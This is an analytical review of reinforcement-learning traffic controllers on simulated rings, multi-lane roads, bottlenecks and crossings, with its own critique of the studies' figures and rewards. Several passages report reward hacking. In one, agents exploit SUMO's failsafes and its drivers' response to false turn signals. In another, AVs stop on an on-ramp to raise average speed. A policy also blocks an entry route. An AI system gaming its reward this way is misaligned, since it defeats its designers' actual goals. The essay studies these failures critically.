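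The simulator may also have shaped the gaps. SUMO and the Flow software include failsafes, checks that override an acceleration when it would risk a collision, and Wu and colleagues warn that learned controllers are prone to exploiting them. A check that allowed for a one-second reaction time would hold a car about one second behind a leader moving at the same speed, which is roughly where the AVs ended up. An agent that accelerated as hard as it could and relied on the check to prevent collisions would produce the same average speeds as one that had learned to follow closely. The human drivers would speed up either way, but if the check set the gaps, the one-second figure is a result of the simulator's settings and is little evidence of what the agents learned. Training the agents without the checks, or penalising them each time a check overrides them, could show which explanation is right.

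The reward also changed over the project. For the ring with one learning car, the August 2017 slides give it as the deviation from a target velocity, so the experimenters had specified how fast the traffic should go. The average-speed reward in *Flow* sets no target, which gives better grounds for calling the extra speed emergent.

### Many descriptions of the same road

*Emergent Behaviors* also introduced state equivalence classes, which reduce the number of samples needed to train a policy that observes many cars.

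The network receives the cars as a list. Suppose one human-driven car is 10 m along the track at 3 m/s and another is 40 m along at 4 m/s. Swapping their places in the list changes the network's input, although the traffic and the right response to it stay the same. Nineteen human-driven cars can be listed in about 10¹⁷ orders. The network is not built to treat all these orders as the same situation, so it may have to learn the right response to each one separately.

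In their slides, Wu and colleagues call this a combinatorial explosion and propose a remedy. They group all descriptions of the same situation into one class, choose one description to represent it, and convert every observation in the class to that description before the network receives it. They do this by "selective sorting" of the list. In the example above, sorting by position would make the two lists identical. The sorting is presumably selective because each of the network's outputs has to go to a particular AV, so the AVs must keep their places in the list.

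The device is of limited use on a single-lane ring because the cars cannot pass one another. Their order stays the same throughout a run, although experimenters can shuffle it between runs. On a road with several lanes, the order changes constantly as cars overtake.

Sorting also does not let the network handle a different number of cars. *Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes sensitivity to the number of surrounding vehicles from sensitivity to their order. A network with 44 inputs, two per car, fits a ring of 22 cars but has no inputs for a twenty-third. The one-car policy avoided this problem because it observed only itself and its leader.

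### Percentages that do not match the speeds

The percentage improvements reported in *Flow* conflict with its own speeds. Its summary table gives 4.07 per cent for three AVs and 27.07 per cent for eleven, but the stated speeds are improvements of 7.2 and 28.7 per cent over the uniform-flow speed of 3.45 m/s.

A different baseline does not resolve this discrepancy. According to the caption, the baseline is the setting without automation. Stop-and-go traffic is slower than uniform flow, so the gains over it would have to be larger than 7.2 and 28.7 per cent, but the table's figures are smaller. The table's entry for the two-lane ring, 6.09 per cent, matches the speed stated for that ring if the baseline is uniform flow. If the single-lane entries use that baseline too, they imply speeds of 3.59 and 4.38 m/s, perhaps from other runs. At 3.59 m/s the three AVs would have gaps of about 4.6 m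 instead of 3.9 m, while the eleven would still have about 4.5 m. The evidence for the one-second rule therefore comes mainly from the result for eleven cars.

The abstract claims that "in all cases" the learned policies beat human driving by at least 40 per cent with only 5 to 10 per cent of the vehicles automated, which neither set of figures supports. Three of the table's five entries are below 40 per cent. Three AVs among 22 cars make up 14 per cent of the traffic and eleven make up half, both above the abstract's range. The only entry that fits the claim is one AV among 14 cars on a figure-eight track, with an improvement of 57 per cent. Perhaps the abstract compares the ring results with the stop-and-go wave, but 3.70 m/s would be a 40 per cent gain only if the wave averaged about 2.6 m/s. The speeds are safer to use than the percentage improvements.

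### Platoons that include human drivers

Unbroken strings of automated cars like those on the ring would be rare in ordinary traffic. If half of all cars were automated and randomly mixed with the others, the chance that any given eleven consecutive cars were all automated would be about 1 in 2,000.

In conventional platooning schemes, only vehicles that can communicate by radio may join, so one ordinary car in the wrong place splits the platoon. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that lets ordinary cars join. An automated car with a radio link observes its neighbours with lidar, radar and cameras, and broadcasts the neighbours' speed, acceleration and spacing to the rest of the platoon. A platoon can then consist of two such cars with two human drivers between them. Cars without a radio link cannot be first or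 last, and the platoon breaks up and re-forms if any member drops out of sight.

When these platoons could admit ordinary cars freely, they grew quickly, which made disturbances more likely to spread through the traffic. This is partly because human drivers follow the car ahead in the same way inside a platoon as outside it, so drivers like the simulated ones on the ring would still amplify slow swings in speed after joining.

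Engineers want longer platoons because they can carry more traffic. Qin and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate by Sala and Soriguera that ideal platooning could increase one lane's capacity 5.3-fold, to more than 12,000 vehicles an hour. Qin and colleagues also cite work showing that capacity can fall again once platoons pass a critical size. Recommended maximum lengths differ between studies, depending on what each study aimed to improve.

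Qin and colleagues train agents to organise platoons, whereas Wu and colleagues, in the ring experiment, fixed which vehicles were in the string and trained a policy to choose accelerations. Qin and colleagues use a reward that weighs capacity against stability. Training is centralised, but each vehicle then makes its platooning decisions from local observations, so the vehicles don't need the central computer that the ring experiment relied on.

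In simulation, the learned strategy improved the team's measure of stability by 51 per cent when more than a tenth of the vehicles were automated and connected. At low shares of such vehicles, it cut the peak of a collision-risk measure by 53 per cent, and it also reduced fuel use while disturbances were spreading. The simulated road was a straight single lane without ramps, and messages between vehicles arrived without delay. Platoons also formed and dissolved instantly, so the simulation left out the disturbance that a real platoon would cause to the traffic behind it while its cars closed up or dropped back.

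## Learning cars on a two-lane ring

On a single-lane ring, automated cars can only choose how fast to drive. On a two-lane ring, they can also change lanes. But each lane of a crowded ring is string unstable and forms its own stop-and-go waves, and a car that steadies one lane does not directly steady the other.

### Six learning cars, three to a lane

In *Flow*, Wu and colleagues put 44 vehicles on a two-lane ring 230 m long, which gave each lane the same density as their single-lane ring. A single policy controlled six AVs. It observed the position, speed and lane of every vehicle and returned an acceleration and a lane-change command for each AV. The 38 human-driven cars followed the IDM and could change lanes according to SUMO's lane-changing rules.

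The six AVs started one behind another in the outer lane. The trained policy spread them out, three to a lane, and kept both lanes free of stop-and-go waves. The average speed was 3.66 m/s, compared with 3.45 m/s in uniform flow. Wu and colleagues likewise report on the project page for their 2017 paper that a few AVs balance themselves across the lanes and stabilise both.

The speed is close to the 3.70 m/s that three AVs reached on the single-lane ring. Each lane has three AVs among about 22 cars and behaves much like that ring, so the new emergent behaviour is the balancing between the lanes.

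The rule estimated for the AVs on the single-lane ring, a one-second gap without the human drivers' extra 2 m, helps explain why balancing pays. If the AVs here follow it too, and a lane holds n cars, k of them automated, all moving at a steady speed v, then

n·v = 230 − 7n + 2k

The left-hand side is the sum of the speeds in that lane. Adding the two lanes gives 460 − 7·44 + 2·6 = 164, or 3.73 m/s per car, regardless of how the cars are split between the lanes. So in steady traffic, the system-wide reward is no higher with three AVs in each lane than with six in one.

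Spreading the AVs across both lanes must help by preventing stop-and-go waves, which return and slow traffic in a lane with no AV. Even one AV in the second lane could be enough, since a single AV can stabilise a ring of 22 cars. An even split probably makes the task easier because each AV then has fewer human drivers behind it to amplify disturbances.

The human drivers probably helped balance the lanes too. If three AVs had moved to the inner lane and no other car had changed lanes, the outer lane would have held 19 cars and the inner lane 25. The same formula gives speeds of about 5.4 and 2.4 m/s, so drivers in the inner lane would have had good reason to switch lanes. Wu and colleagues give no result for six AVs that have to stay in the outer lane, so the experiment does not show how much of the extra speed comes from balancing the lanes.

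### One learning car and its turn signal

Yan and colleagues studied a harder problem, with one AV among 44 vehicles on two-lane rings of 240 to 260 m. The AV started in the outer lane and was the only vehicle that could change lanes. It observed its own speed and lane, and the speeds and relative positions of the nearest cars ahead and behind in both lanes. At each step the policy chose an acceleration and a lane.

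They trained one policy for each of their two rewards. With the own-speed reward, the car stayed in the outer lane and settled at a constant speed, which removed the waves there. It ignored the inner lane, where the waves continued.

With the system-wide reward, the car also stayed in the outer lane at a steady speed, but it flashed its turn signal. Simulated drivers in the inner lane slowed down in response, and the waves in that lane faded too. This policy gave the highest average speed at almost every ring length. The car itself sometimes travelled more slowly than under the own-speed reward, which Yan and colleagues attribute to slightly worse smoothing in its own lane.

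The own-speed policy also flickered the signal frequently, but this did not calm the inner lane. Yan and colleagues say that telling the two signal patterns apart will take further work. The car may have kept flickering the signal because the own-speed reward did not discourage it. If a request for the inner lane rarely leads to a move, it hardly affects the AV's own speed, so training does little to make such requests more or less likely. Under the system-wide reward, the same request changes the speeds of the cars in the inner lane, so training can shape its timing.

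The car may have signalled without changing lanes because it lacked space. On a 250 m ring with 22 cars in each lane, the gaps in steady traffic are about 6.4 m. A 5 m car would fit with less than a metre to spare at either end, and SUMO's safety checks would normally block such a move. Changing lanes would also have left the outer lane without a car to absorb its waves.

### Why the signal works in the simulator

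Yan and colleagues say this behaviour exploits a flaw in SUMO. The simulated drivers give way to a car that signals a lane change even if it never makes one, so one AV can influence two lanes at once without penalty. The trick can work indefinitely because the IDM has no memory, so a simulated driver who has braked for many false signals is no less likely to brake for the next.

Yan and colleagues defend the result by noting that real drivers may also slow down when a car ahead in another lane tries to move in front of them. That is plausible for a single, genuine request, but the learned strategy needs drivers to keep yielding to a car that flickers its signal and stays in its lane. Many people would soon ignore it, and some would close the gap to keep it out. The defence is a reason to expect some response on a real road, but not one strong or lasting enough to suppress waves.

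The simulated road's layout also helps. In SUMO, the inner and outer lanes are the same length, so steady traffic moves at the same speed in both and the AV can stay beside the same neighbours. On a real circle with lanes 3.5 m wide, the inner lane would be about 22 m shorter. Each of its 22 cars would have a metre less room and would travel about 1 m/s more slowly. The AV would pass a different car roughly every ten seconds and would have to start over in influencing each one.

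Yan and colleagues also wrote a simple rule to imitate the learned car. It works like their target-speed rule for the single-lane ring, without signalling or lane changes. The rule smoothed traffic in the AV's own lane well, but in almost all cases it gave a lower average speed across both lanes than the system-wide policy. Much of that difference is probably due to the learned car's signalling, so it depends on drivers responding to signals as SUMO's do.

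Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score in the simulator, even if it depends on responses that real drivers would not give. Steady driving on the single-lane ring has independent support, because Stern and colleagues' controlled car suppressed waves among real drivers, but the signalling strategy has none. It may be close to the best that one car can do on this simulated road, but it mainly reflects how SUMO's drivers respond to a lane-change request. Retraining the AV among drivers who learn to ignore false signals would show whether any of the benefit remains.

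### A theory of one car alternating between two lanes

A car could also influence both lanes by driving in each of them in turn. Li, Dong and Wu (2023), in *Hybrid System Stability Analysis of Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, worked out when this would stabilise the traffic. They write that under earlier learned policies, one AV stabilised a two-lane ring "by rapidly switching between the lanes". Yan and colleagues, who include Cathy Wu, say instead that their car influenced the inner lane without physically changing lane, so the theory analyses a related strategy, not the one that the agent learned.

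The model has two lanes, each 400 m around, with 19 human-driven cars in each and one AV that moves between them. The human drivers never change lanes. They follow the optimal velocity model, which takes the same three inputs as the IDM but uses a different formula. Li and colleagues chose its settings so that a lane without the AV develops stop-and-go waves. While the AV is in a lane, it uses the kind of controller Zheng and colleagues derived, with full information about that lane.

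Engineers call this a hybrid system because it combines smooth changes in the cars' speeds and gaps with sudden jumps when the AV switches lanes. The AV moves instantly to the same position in the other lane and keeps its speed.

To measure how uneven a lane is, Li and colleagues add two variances:

S = variance of the gaps + variance of the speeds

A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. S is zero when all cars in the lane have equal gaps and speeds, and it is large when a wave bunches some cars together and leaves others far apart. The sum of S over the two lanes covers the whole road. It measures only evenness, so a low value does not mean the traffic is fast.

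Variance is measured from the cars' own current average, which avoids a problem with measuring how far the lane is from uniform flow. Uniform flow itself changes when the AV changes lanes. The model treats cars as points with no length, so 20 cars on a 400 m lane have gaps of 20 m and 19 cars have gaps of about 21 m.

Three things change S as the AV alternates between the lanes:

1. While the AV is in a lane, its controller makes the traffic more even. In the curves that Li and colleagues fitted to their simulations, S halves about every 3 seconds.
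2. After the AV leaves, S at first keeps falling, because the driver behind closes up the hole it left. In the fitted curves, S drops to about a third of its starting value in 3.5 seconds. The lane's own instability then takes over, and S doubles about every 21 seconds.
3. Each switch changes S at once, usually for the worse. When the AV leaves, the gap ahead of it and the gap behind it merge into one. When it enters the other lane, it splits a gap in two.

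When the AV leaves a lane in uniform flow, 20 gaps of 20 m become 18 gaps of 20 m and one of 40 m. By calculation, this raises S, the variance of the gaps, from zero to 19.9. Li and colleagues measured an average jump of 19.3 in a simulation where the AV had enough time to settle the lane before leaving. When the AV enters a settled lane in the middle of a gap, the corresponding calculation gives a jump of 10.0, and they measured 10.4.

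### Short, medium and long stays

Whether the AV stabilises both lanes depends on how long it stays in each before switching. Li and colleagues simulated four intervals, one in each of the four ranges their analysis predicts.

| Time in each lane (s) | Average jump in S when the AV leaves | Average jump in S when it enters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.2 | Both lanes stay smooth |
| 8.5 | 53.5 | 13.1 | Waves in both lanes |
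| 30 | 19.3 | 10.4 | Both lanes stay fairly smooth |
| 120 | 18.9 | 6.9 | The lane without the AV develops waves |

With a 3-second interval, the AV returns to a lane before the drivers there have had much time to react to its absence. If switching were instant, re-entering would exactly undo the effect of leaving. The AV then acts as if there were a copy of it in each lane, which Li and colleagues call the "phantom car" effect. S is also still falling throughout each lane's time without the AV. The human drivers settle into nearly equal gaps of about 21 m, as though the AV were not there, but its presence keeps the waves from growing.

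The trouble at 8.5 seconds comes from how the AV clears a wave. It first opens a long gap ahead and closes it only when the traffic has evened out. If it changes lanes before closing the gap, that gap and the one behind the AV combine into a very large one. The lane it enters is also uneven, because it left that lane too early as well. The AV therefore spends each short stay dealing with the disturbance from the previous one, and neither lane settles.

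After 30 seconds, the AV has evened out the traffic in its lane and brought its own gap back to normal, so it leaves a much smaller hole when it switches lanes. In the fitted curves, S then falls and grows back by roughly as much over the 30 seconds without the AV, ending at about 0.8 times its value just after the switch. Over 120 seconds without the AV, the same curves give a 16-fold increase.

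These curves come from single-lane simulations and underestimate the trouble at 8.5 seconds, implying that a stay of that length would cut S by 86 per cent. Progress was much slower in the two-lane simulation, so Li and colleagues reduced the rate of improvement to a quarter, which makes the cut about 39 per cent. They also set the predicted jumps to high, middle or low values by reasoning about each case. The theory convincingly explains why an unstable range would lie between two stable ones, but its location comes from the simulations. These tested only four intervals, so the boundaries could lie anywhere between 3 and 8.5 seconds, between 8.5 and 30, and between 30 and 120. They would also shift with a different driver model or number of cars.

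When the AV leaves a lane of n cars with a gap a ahead of it and b behind it, the jump in S includes the term 2ab/(n − 1). The AV can shrink this term, and so make switching less disruptive, by closing up on its leader before it leaves. Li and colleagues had it do so during the second half of each stay, and the jump on leaving fell markedly at switching intervals of both 8.5 and 30 seconds. They then let the AV shift each switch by up to 10 per cent of the interval, so that it could wait for enough room and a similar speed in the other lane. This also reduced the jump on entering.

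Real lane changes are harder than those in the model. They take several seconds, during which the car affects both lanes. A car also needs room for its own length, which matters little with 20 m between cars but would rule out most lane changes on the crowded rings in *Flow*. The human drivers in the model cannot change lanes, so they cannot overtake the AV or move into the gap it leaves, although such moves often disturb traffic on real roads.

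### Highway patrol traffic breaks

Li and colleagues compare the phantom car to a "traffic break", a manoeuvre in which a highway patrol car slows several lanes at once. According to Utah Highway Patrol's *Traffic Slow Downs*, the trooper turns on the emergency lights and weaves across all lanes, and drivers must not pass. Troopers do this to clear debris, to let construction vehicles enter a busy highway, or to create a safe gap in traffic for visiting dignitaries. A traffic break usually takes one or two minutes.

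A California Highway Patrol sergeant gives a similar account in ABC30's *Know the Road with the CHP*. The officer weaves across the road to slow traffic to a safe speed before it reaches a hazard, which gives someone time to remove it. Drivers farther back may never see the hazard. In the Los Angeles Times' *When CHP Slows Down Traffic, It Has Good Reason*, a reader complains of slowing down for miles behind a swerving patrol car with no accident or emergency ahead.

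In both manoeuvres, one vehicle controls several lanes by moving between them. But a trooper slows everyone down to open an empty stretch of road ahead, and drivers stay behind because of the emergency lights and the law. The phantom car is meant to keep traffic moving evenly, and drivers respond to it as they would to any other car in front. Li and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied how traffic breaks affect stability. Their theory shows that one car can, in principle, smooth traffic in two lanes by weaving between them, but not that a patrol car's traffic break smooths the traffic behind it.

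Li and colleagues consider very rapid switching, such as a lane change every 3 seconds, impractical because of the physical limits of moving a vehicle and because it could disrupt other traffic. They see more promise in the second stable range, which includes an AV staying 30 seconds in each lane.

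## Rewarding the car's own speed or everyone's

If a learning car smooths traffic because its reward counts everyone's speed, rewarding only its own speed should change how it drives. This happened on the two-lane ring, where only the car with the system-wide reward calmed the other lane. The choice of reward made no such difference on a single lane. Yan and colleagues also ran their 22-car experiment with the own-speed reward, and the car removed the stop-and-go waves at every ring length, as it did with the system-wide reward.

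### Why the two rewards agree on one closed lane

Cars on a single-lane ring can't overtake, so the distances any two of them cover always differ by less than one lap. A training run in this experiment lasts 1,000 seconds, so the average speeds of two cars on a 250 m ring can differ by at most 0.25 m/s. The AV's average speed is therefore almost the same as the average speed of all the cars.

This also applies to short gaps. By the earlier estimate for strings of AVs, a 22-car ring speeds up by about 0.09 m/s for each AV that drops the extra 2 m of gap human drivers keep. The AV's own speed rises by the same amount, so closing the gap raises an own-speed reward as much as a system-wide one.

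The two rewards agree only over a long enough period. An AV can gain speed for a few seconds by catching up with its leader, but it loses that speed later when it has to brake. The discount factor, which Yan and colleagues tuned between 0.9 and 0.9999, determines how much the later loss counts. A reward loses half its weight in less than a second at 0.9 and after more than eleven minutes at 0.9999. A small wave takes about 25 seconds to return to the same car, so an AV rewarded for its own speed can learn to absorb waves only if the discount factor is near the top of that range.

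The ring shape also matters because on an open road a wave never comes back to the car that passed it on, and only the drivers behind benefit if someone absorbs it. In simulations reported in *Reinforcement learning-based adaptive speed controllers in mixed autonomy condition* (2024), the controlled car drove 27 per cent more slowly on average while the traffic behind it sped up by 17 per cent, behaviour that a reward for the car's own speed would not produce.

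### What an exit changes

When cars can leave the road, a conflict can arise even if every AV receives the same reward. Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, studied a simplified San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. If too many vehicles enter at once, the bottleneck clogs and fewer get through, so some AVs have to wait. At each step, every AV received the same reward, based on the number of vehicles that had just left the road.

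Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two cars each either go or wait. If both go, they cause congestion and each receives 1. If only one goes, traffic flows well and each should receive 2. But a car stops receiving rewards once it leaves the road, so the car that went receives nothing.

| One car's reward | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Goes, and rewards continue after the exit | 1 | 2 |
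| Waits, and rewards continue after the exit | 2 | 0 |
| Goes, and rewards stop at the exit | 1 | 0 |
| Waits, and rewards stop at the exit | 2 | 0 |

If a car stops earning rewards when it exits, waiting is never worse than going, so both cars may wait forever. To solve this, the team sent every vehicle that left back to the entrance during training, making the open road a loop. They switched this off for testing because cars could otherwise learn to manipulate the bottleneck across repeated trips.

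### Sharing one reward among many cars

The bridge simulation had between 20 and 200 AVs learning from one shared reward. Working out which agent's actions produced a reward, called the credit-assignment problem, gets harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose 100 AVs each try something slightly different, and each choice moves the shared reward up or down by one unit. The other 99 choices typically add up to a change of about ten units. An AV would need about a hundred trials to average this noise down to the size of its own effect.

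Delayed rewards make the problem worse. On the bridge, an AV's decision to enter brought no reward for 20 steps or more. Once the road had clogged, one car holding back changed almost nothing, so AVs could not easily learn that holding back helps.

A difference reward deals with this by comparing what happened with a simulation in which one agent is missing. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, applied the idea to AVs that choose routes through a city:

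reward = −(own travel time) − β · (travel time the AV's presence adds for everyone else)

With β at zero, each AV minimises only its own travel time. In a simulation of Ingolstadt with 1,035 vehicles, 40 per cent of them automated, this shortened the AVs' trips by 3.74 per cent compared with the time before automation but lengthened the human drivers' trips by 1.66 per cent. With β at 0.1, the AVs' trips were 3.79 per cent shorter and the human drivers' trips 1.06 per cent longer than before automation. The improvement for human drivers from raising β is about three times the variation between runs. The improvement for AVs is far smaller than that variation, although Psarou and colleagues report that it appeared in both cities they tested.

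In Ingolstadt, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 made total travel time slightly worse than with selfish AVs, although in theory the city should benefit as β rises towards 1, where the reward would cover an AV's full effect on total travel time. One probable reason is that a larger β also adds noise to the reward, because the added time is a sum over more than a thousand trips, many of which change a little when one car is removed from the simulation. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs an extra simulation for each AV on each day of training, or more than four million in all.

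Local rewards are the usual, cheaper substitute. They score each AV on quantities measured at the car itself. Kreidieh and colleagues, who trained AVs on rings for later use on a simulated highway, gave credit assignment as their reason for choosing one:

reward = −0.005 · (v − V)² − 0.1 · (acceleration)²

Here v is the AV's own speed and V is the uniform-flow speed for the density of the ring. The highest possible reward is zero, which the AV gets by driving steadily at V. Driving 1 m/s faster or slower than V lowers the reward as much as accelerating at about 0.22 m/s².

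The formula measures only the AV's own motion, but V depends on the whole ring. The experimenters calculate it from the number of cars, the length of the road and the formula for human drivers, none of which the AV observes. The reward therefore already specifies that traffic should move at a constant speed and what that speed is, which is most of the solution that an agent rewarded for average speed has to find itself.

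The formula also discourages improving on that solution. It would have penalised the string of eleven AVs in *Flow* for exceeding the uniform-flow speed. The target speed may not exist outside the ring. Kreidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their highway, a simulated mile of the I-210 in Los Angeles, has no optimal uniform-flow speed, so they measured how long vehicles spent stopped instead.

Yan and colleagues avoid targets like this. In their experiments with several AVs, all the cars use one policy and learn from a shared objective, such as the number of vehicles that get through. They expect the method to work on much larger road systems only if the objective can be split into local ones and the number of decisions stays manageable.

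### Self-interested cars on a three-lane ring

Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, asked whether AVs that pursue their own speed can still help everyone. They call this outcome collective rationality, a game theory term for cooperation that emerges among self-interested agents. They count it as achieved if human-driven cars and AVs both travel, on average, at least as fast as they would without the learned behaviour.

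The road was a three-lane ring, 1,000 m long, in SUMO. Twelve scenarios combined four densities, from 15 to 43 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, with AV shares of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The AVs learned only when to change lanes. The IDM set every vehicle's acceleration, and SUMO's own rules decided when human-driven cars changed lanes. Each AV observed the vehicles within 100 m and received

reward = w₁ · (own speed) − w₂ · (1 if it changes lane, otherwise 0)

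where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The AVs shared one network, which trained for 2,000 episodes in each scenario. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same traffic with SUMO's rules choosing the AVs' lanes too.

The results depend heavily on the assumed gaps between vehicles. Human drivers kept at least 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle, while an AV kept 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven car and only 1 second behind another AV. AVs therefore take up less road when they follow one another.

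After training, the AVs changed lanes less often than under SUMO's rules, and the human-driven cars changed more often. In one run with 75 per cent AVs, the AVs gathered in the middle and left lanes and formed strings, while the human-driven cars shifted towards the right lane. The maximum flow rose by 90 vehicles per hour per lane with 25 per cent AVs, 130 with 50 per cent and 98 with 75 per cent.

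The assumed gaps explain much of this pattern. If a share p of the cars is automated, the average time gap is 0.25·p·(1 − p) seconds shorter when AVs follow only other AVs than when the cars are mixed at random. This reduction is largest when half the cars are automated, which is also where the reported gain was largest. At that share, with 5 m cars travelling at 20 m/s and 2 m standstill gaps, it would add about 85 vehicles per hour per lane. The reported gain of 130 is larger, so something else probably contributed, perhaps the AVs' less frequent lane changes.

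The claim that everyone benefits needs some qualification, because in some scenarios AVs trained to maximise their own speed were slightly slower than AVs that followed SUMO's rules. Human-driven cars passed the test in all twelve scenarios when Chen and colleagues allowed a 1 per cent loss of speed, but the team had to allow 4 per cent for both groups to pass. They regard this loss of speed as an acceptable trade-off.

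They also estimated how the two groups shared the benefits, by fitting an earlier game-theoretic model to the simulated speeds. In that model the groups bargain over road space, and the surplus is the space left once each has enough to match its speed in fully mixed traffic. The best fit gives 64.84 per cent of this surplus to human drivers and 35.16 per cent to AVs. These shares come from the fitted model and do not directly measure time saved. Chen and colleagues suggest that AVs may take less because their passengers already enjoy more leisure and less stress, but the simulated AVs' reward does not include these benefits.

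The study shows that a system-wide reward is not always necessary. Rewarding an AV's own speed works here because an AV that joins other AVs can gain speed itself while freeing road for everyone, whereas the AVs in Ingolstadt could shorten their own trips in ways that delayed other drivers. But the reward is not purely selfish, because the lane-change penalty is partly meant to account for the effect on surrounding traffic. The study also compares the AVs with SUMO's default rules, so it does not show how much more AVs trained on everyone's speed would achieve. The densest scenario has 43 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, about half the density of the single-lane rings where stop-and-go waves form, and the AVs did not learn to control their speed. The result therefore provides little evidence about wave smoothing.

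### Is average speed "socially optimal"?

Kreidieh and colleagues describe the 2017 ring experiments as having "socially optimal objectives". A higher average speed means shorter travel times for everyone on a closed single lane, but on a road with entrances, average speed can rise while travel times get longer.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AVs to maximise average speed at an on-ramp simulated in Flow, then checked commute times. AVs with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. AVs with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged, so the more numerous cars on the highway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time, because the people in the stopped AVs never arrived. A stationary car lowers the average speed by the same amount at every step,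 no matter how long it has already waited.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same task as an example of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the written reward while defeating its purpose. In *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), the policy blocked one of two entry routes so that cars on the other could drive very fast. Vehicles still waiting to enter the simulation did not count towards the reward. The designers added penalties for cars that were stationary or moving at less than 0.3 m/s.

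An average can also hide who gains and who loses. This hardly matters on a single-lane ring, where every car has nearly the same average speed. In Ingolstadt, Psarou and colleagues also tried adding the social term for only the tenth of AVs whose routes mattered most. Those cars' trips became 0.18 per cent longer than before automation, while the other AVs' trips became 4.21 per cent shorter. Owners of the cooperative cars would have good reason to switch the social term off. A Berkeley dissertation, *Exploring the Potential of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Autonomy Transportation Systems*, warns that selfish drivers may exploit the benefits AVs bring. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), which simulates 18 intersections in Colorado Springs, includes a penalty for unequal queues in its reward.

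A controller that removes a wave often improves both fuel use and speed, but not always. Stern and colleagues' PI controller saved fuel but let slightly fewer cars pass per hour, so it would score slightly worse under a reward based on average speed. The conflict is sharper at highway speeds because air resistance rises steeply with speed. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that its learned policies became more energy-efficient as denser traffic lowered their average speed. Adding energy to the reward can therefore favour slower driving on a clear road.

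Safety conflicts with average speed most directly over the gaps between cars. The eleven AVs in *Flow* gained speed by following closely, and a reward that penalised short gaps would remove some or all of that gain. Average speed does not measure the added risk, and SUMO's checks prevent most collisions that might otherwise lower the score.

*EnduRL* (2023) weights speed and acceleration differently depending on the design goal. On its ring road, AVs designed for efficiency receive a reward of 0.75 times a speed term minus 2 times the size of their acceleration. For AVs designed for safety and stability, the factors are 0.15 and 4, so the weight on acceleration is ten times as large relative to the weight on speed. Both designs also adjust the reward according to the state of congestion.

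When Pan and colleagues set the reward's penalty for acceleration too low, the AVs still did well on the true objective, but when they set the penalty for lane changes too low, performance on that objective dropped sharply as the neural networks grew. Describing the goal in words may not prevent such errors. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for three tasks, including highway driving. Even when the model was given an extremely detailed description, its reward was often no better aligned with the intended one than a reward it wrote with no description. Learning the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes worked better.

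None of these rewards accounts for the extra trips that faster roads may attract. The number of cars on a ring is fixed, and even Psarou and colleagues' simulated city has the same travellers every day. If shorter travel times drew more drivers onto a real road, some of the gain in speed would disappear, and total fuel use could rise even if each car used less.

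## Crossings and merges, from a figure eight to city networks

On a plain ring, the only problem to fix is instability. At a crossing or a merge, two streams of traffic must share the same few metres of road, so some cars have to wait however smoothly everyone drives. A learning car helps there mainly by influencing when each car goes.

### A track that crosses itself

Wu and colleagues tested this with a figure eight. Two loops of 30 m radius meet at a crossing with no traffic light, where SUMO's right-of-way rules prevent crashes. The single-lane track is 402 m long and carries 14 cars, which each drive over the crossing twice per lap. A single policy observed the position and speed of every car and controlled either one car or all 14. The reward was again mainly the average speed.

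On the figure eight, 14 IDM drivers average about 5 m/s because they queue at the crossing and go through one by one, as at a stop sign. Instability causes almost none of this slowdown. On a plain ring of the same length, the same drivers would travel at about 19.5 m/s with gaps of 23.7 m, a spacing at which they just meet the condition for string stability.

With one AV, the cars moved about 1.5 times as fast. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with average speed as the only reward and found that the AV speeds up traffic by slowing down until the other 13 cars have gathered behind it, then speeding up and leading them round in a single line. They call this "snaking". The whole line goes through the crossing together, so the cars no longer alternate there.

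A line can snake only if its tail leaves the crossing before its head returns. The track between one pass over the crossing and the next is 201 m long. Fourteen 5 m cars, with 13 gaps of 2 + v metres between them, take up 96 + 13v metres, so the line fits if v is at most about 8.1 m/s. The AV's best speed is therefore just under that limit, with the line filling one loop while the other is empty.

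Yan and colleagues could imitate the learned car with the rule they had used on the ring, a single target speed. On the figure eight, though, the target speed keeps the line of cars short enough to clear the crossing, whereas on the ring it left room to absorb a wave. The right speed also increases with track size. By the same arithmetic, it roughly doubles from the smallest to the largest figure eight they used, from about 5.5 to 10.7 m/s. One policy came close to the best target speed on all the figure eights, although it had to infer that speed from the other cars' positions and speeds.

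When the policy controlled all 14 cars, they wove through the crossing without queuing and averaged about 14 m/s. At that speed, a car enters the crossing about once a second and takes half a second to clear it. The spacing also has to be uneven. With equal gaps, which work well on a plain ring, each car would reach the crossing at the same moment as the car half a track away, causing seven collisions.

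Real cars could hardly drive like this. On a curve of 30 m radius, a car going 14 m/s has a sideways acceleration of 6.5 m/s², two thirds of gravity, which few passengers would tolerate. The IDM has no term for sideways force, so it doesn't slow cars for the curve.

The article's figures for full automation are inconsistent. The text describes an improvement of almost three times, from 5 to 14 m/s, which is a gain of 180 per cent, but the summary table gives 150.49 per cent, which would raise 5 m/s to only about 12.5 m/s. For one AV, the text's 1.5 times and the table's 57.45 per cent differ only by rounding. The table's figure implies about 7.9 m/s, close to the estimated limit for a snaking line.

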